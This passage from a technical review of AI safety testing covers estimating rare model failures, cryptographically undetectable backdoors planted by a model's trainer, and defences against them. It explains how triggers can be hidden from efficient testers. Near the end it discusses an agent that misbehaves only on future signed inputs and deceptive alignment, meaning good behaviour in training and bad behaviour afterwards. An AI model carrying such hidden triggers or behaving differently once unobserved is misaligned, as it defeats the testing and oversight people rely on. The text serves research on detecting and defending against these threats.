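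Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. They note that training a copy to fail as often as possible can worsen under-coverage, because the copy tends to concentrate on the failures that are easiest to find.

Angell and colleagues try to prevent this by mixing the original model's token probabilities into the copy's, so that the copy can give every answer the original can. But the copy may still give some of those answers far less often than the original does. With 10% of the original mixed in at every token, a ten-token answer can be up to ten billion times less probable under the copy.

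Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolating along the slope for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer functions, which could fail in several ways, the amplified model did not always reproduce every type of failure, and importance sampling estimates were sometimes far from the true rate. Extrapolation avoided these large errors as long as the researchers measured the slope before failures became so common that the line flattened.

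Extrapolation also depends on which failures appear in the amplified model. Reversing the safety training makes a failure more common only if the training had made it rarer. If the training didn't affect a failure or introduced a new one, the amplified model won't produce it more often, and the tester may never see it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that samples only from the original model, without an altered copy, and gives more of its budget to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. The method resembles multi-level splitting and probably has the same limitation. If a harmful answer looks ordinary until its last few words, it can't be detected early enough for the method to help.

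### Scoring the estimates

To compare methods, researchers need a way to score an estimate p̂ against the true probability p. The squared difference is unsuitable because an estimate of 1 in a million is almost as close to 1 in a billion as zero is. Wu and Hilton use

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio between the two. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so it penalises false reassurance more. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjust each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

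Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^a dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and a sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At a = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high is about as bad as one ten times too low. Higher values penalise underestimates more, and a = 2 with ε = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. For any a, someone unsure of p minimises their expected loss by reporting their average estimate, so they have no incentive to exaggerate.

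The choice of a, which sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates, can change which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu adapted multi-level splitting to work on a network's activations. With roughly equal penalties, their method was better than extrapolation for two of the three small models and about equal for the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, extrapolation could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer that bias, but one who has to investigate every alarm might not.

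Yang and colleagues measure how many orders of magnitude an estimate's error stays within in 95% of repeated tests. Average error, by contrast, can be deceptively small when the tester happens to miss the rare samples with enormous weights. In the example with two kinds of mistake, their measure would correctly show an error of one order of magnitude.

Each of these scores requires the true probability, which researchers have to measure by random testing. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. The experiments with events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 therefore used models with at most 2.6 billion weights and events that a computer could check automatically. The methods' accuracy for equally rare and harmful behaviour in the largest models is unknown.

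## Planted failures that no efficient search can find

The failures in earlier sections arose by accident, but someone who trains a model can also plant failures in it. Researchers call a planted failure a backdoor, and an input that sets it off a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the trainer can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient search finds a single trigger, even though the trainer can produce triggers at will.

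Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. For a fee, the company then tells applicants which unimportant details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

### Finding a trigger would mean forging a signature

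The proof relies on digital signatures, which show who sent a message. The signer produces signatures with a secret key and publishes another key that anyone can use to check them. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that for any classifier, there is a second one that gives the same answers except on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester who found a trigger, an input on which the two differ, would have forged a signature, so finding one is infeasible if forgery is infeasible.

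A search is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Modern signature schemes usually aim to make forgery take about 2^128 operations, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion operations per second. An ordinary computer with the key can produce a signature in a fraction of a second.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe they do, but nobody has proved it, and any particular signature scheme could turn out to be weaker than expected.

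Retraining may not remove such a backdoor, because adversarial training needs failing inputs and the tester has none. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a maker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change under further gradient descent. The guarantee covers only the planted failures, so testers can still find any weaknesses the original classifier had.

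### What a tester who reads the weights can find

Access to the weights doesn't make it easier to forge a signature, but it may reveal that the network contains a signature check, because the construction isn't designed to hide it. A tester could then know that the classifier has a backdoor without being able to produce an example of it failing.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a maker can also hide the backdoor's existence, but only for two simple training methods. Both methods give a network one hidden layer with random weights and train only the output layer. The hidden units compute cosines in one method, called random Fourier features, and are ReLUs in the other. The maker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient tester can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, provided certain mathematical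 problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

People without the key may still be able to find a backdoor's triggers, even if they can't detect the backdoor itself. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone can fool the cosine network without the key, using even stronger adversarial examples than the maker's. The same attack must work on honestly trained cosine networks, since otherwise people could use it to detect the backdoor.

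Bogdanov and colleagues achieve both kinds of secrecy for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The failures also differ in kind, since each is a pair of different inputs that get almost the same output. A face-recognition system with this flaw might confuse two strangers.

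In one test, the first layer compressed 100 numbers to 30. The outputs for the planted pair differed by 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reduced the difference only to 0.13. This gap is far larger than the theorem guarantees. With a planted difference this small, a tester with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor, but the researchers think it plausible that no efficient tester could.

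| Method | Networks covered | Can a tester with the weights detect the backdoor? | Can the tester find a failure as strong as the maker's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | any classifier | possibly | no |
| Random cosine units | one hidden layer | no | yes |
| Fixed random first layer | deep, with restrictions | hardly better than guessing | no |

Other researchers have extended these results to more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers networks that a developer has scrambled to protect their contents, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) extends the method for random features to modern image classifiers. One of its CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled 93% of triggered ships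 as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean classifier. The backdoored classifier's ordinary accuracy was 91% instead of 94%, a difference that a buyer would probably miss without a clean version to compare it with.

### Search cost depends on who is searching

Finding a planted failure can take an astronomical amount of computation for every tester and almost none for the person who planted it. Testers' difficulty in finding failures therefore doesn't show that a system is safe from someone who knows more than they did. For example, a backdoored Go program would score as extremely robust on the compute-based measure of robustness if the measure counted only outsiders' attacks.

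The failure probability p also depends on the maker. It is practically zero until an applicant buys a trigger. If one applicant in 1,000 buys one, p rises to at least 0.1%, and no one could have predicted this by testing before release.

The theorem also rules out certifying robustness from behaviour alone. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A maker could turn one into a backdoored classifier in which every input has a trigger close to it. No efficient tester could tell the two apart by querying them, so a test that certified the robust classifier would also certify the backdoored one.

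A verifier that reads the weights can avoid this mistake, but it would run out of time before reaching an answer. It cannot prove that the backdoored classifier is robust, because the classifier isn't, and it cannot find a counterexample efficiently, because that would require forging a signature. A buyer who rejects every classifier without a finished proof is safe from this backdoor, but will also reject many good classifiers.

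### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender doesn't have to find triggers in advance if it can recognise one when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which labels each input 0 or 1.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from the distribution.
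3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two functions that differ only on that input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

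With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with high confidence if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible combination. The defender trains several new models on random inputs labelled by the suspect function, and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with that function on the input just received.

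Suppose d is 100,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion. If the defender trains each new model on 200 million inputs, about four in five training sets will contain no changed answers. The best learning method then errs on at most about 0.05% of inputs, so the models will usually predict what the original function would have answered.

That method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. An attacker can scramble such a circuit so thoroughly that an efficient defender does practically no better than guessing.

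Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 tests or more. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve such a long path, so the defender can flag inputs that take long paths.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that when an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of the training data, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the attacker's rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

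Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the models and the defenders performed at chance.

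The defender in this proof already has examples of triggers, but finding the first one may be the hard part. In another experiment, Kaneko used a search tool with access to the weights to look for triggers made of up to ten secret strings. With up to eight strings, the defender could learn the rule from what the search found, using at most about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten, most attempts failed. The search also used the exact output the model would produce when triggered, which real testers may not know.

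### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences treat a model without first checking it for planted failures. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's answers on noisy copies of an input, can cancel a trigger that makes only a small change. But a maker who knows how much noise the defender will add can use larger changes. The maker can also corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one, so that the vote there is stable but wrong.

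Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this by querying the model far from the suspicious input. The method needs the correct answers to follow a simple pattern. Suppose they come from a linear function f, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. To find f(x), the defender picks a random b and uses

f(x) = 2f(x + b) − f(x + 2b).

Each of the two inputs on the right is completely random on its own, so the maker can't corrupt the model's answers to them without making it visibly inaccurate. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The defender repeats this with new values of b and takes the most common result, whether or not x is a trigger.

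Similar methods work for polynomials. Another method removes backdoors from the whole model when the correct answers follow a structure such as a shallow decision tree. It is unclear whether these methods could work for photographs or text. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, lists as an open question whether natural language has any such structure.

Cryptography can also help prevent backdoors by letting a model's maker prove that it ran the agreed training program. Someone other than the maker must supply the random numbers, because tampering with them was enough to plant a backdoor in the random-feature networks. Such proofs are not yet practical for large models, and they can't show that the training data was trustworthy.

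A defender may also gain from doing more computation after an input arrives. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove under strong cryptographic assumptions that such a defence can be better than any fixed model published in advance.

### Whether accidental failures can be as well hidden

Accidental failures should be easier to find than planted ones, mainly because nobody is trying to hide them in ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuits, and Kaneko's results support this view. Even with 10,000 triggers to learn from, the language models memorised many of the examples but never learned the rule that combined all 16 numbers. This suggests that ordinary training is bad at learning cryptographic rules.

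Searches have also found accidental failures in simulated robots, Go programs, image classifiers and language models, often with modest effort. But if any failures resisted every search, they would be missing from this record.

Bogdanov and colleagues give the clearest evidence that accidental failures can be hard to find. Their honestly trained networks also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, and no efficient algorithm can find them. Nobody planted these pairs, which exist because of the random first layer. They do little harm because nobody has a key to them and they would practically never come up by chance.

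A trigger would be more dangerous if testers couldn't produce it but it turned up later in ordinary use. An AI agent that can run programs could check signatures with standard software, so it wouldn't need to learn how in training. Suppose it misbehaved only when it saw a bank's valid signature on a document dated next year. Testers couldn't forge one today, but the agent would see many next year. There seems to be no evidence that training has produced such an agent, but the theory doesn't rule it out.

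The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses a related possibility, an AI system that behaves well in training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. Training new models and comparing their answers might not defend against this, because the trigger is not random and the new models could learn the same behaviour. Separately trained models can share a failure, as in Go, where the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch had the same weakness as KataGo. Comparing the two might not have revealed it.

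Developers do have one advantage with accidental failures, because they can observe the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues note that even their scrambled circuit would be easy to defend if the defender had the secret key used to build it. Training records might help in a similar way. Using the training log made the humanoid's falls far quicker to find, but that policy had often fallen during training. A log may be much less useful for a failure that never occurred in training. No published study seems to have compared how hard it is to find planted and accidental failures in the same system.
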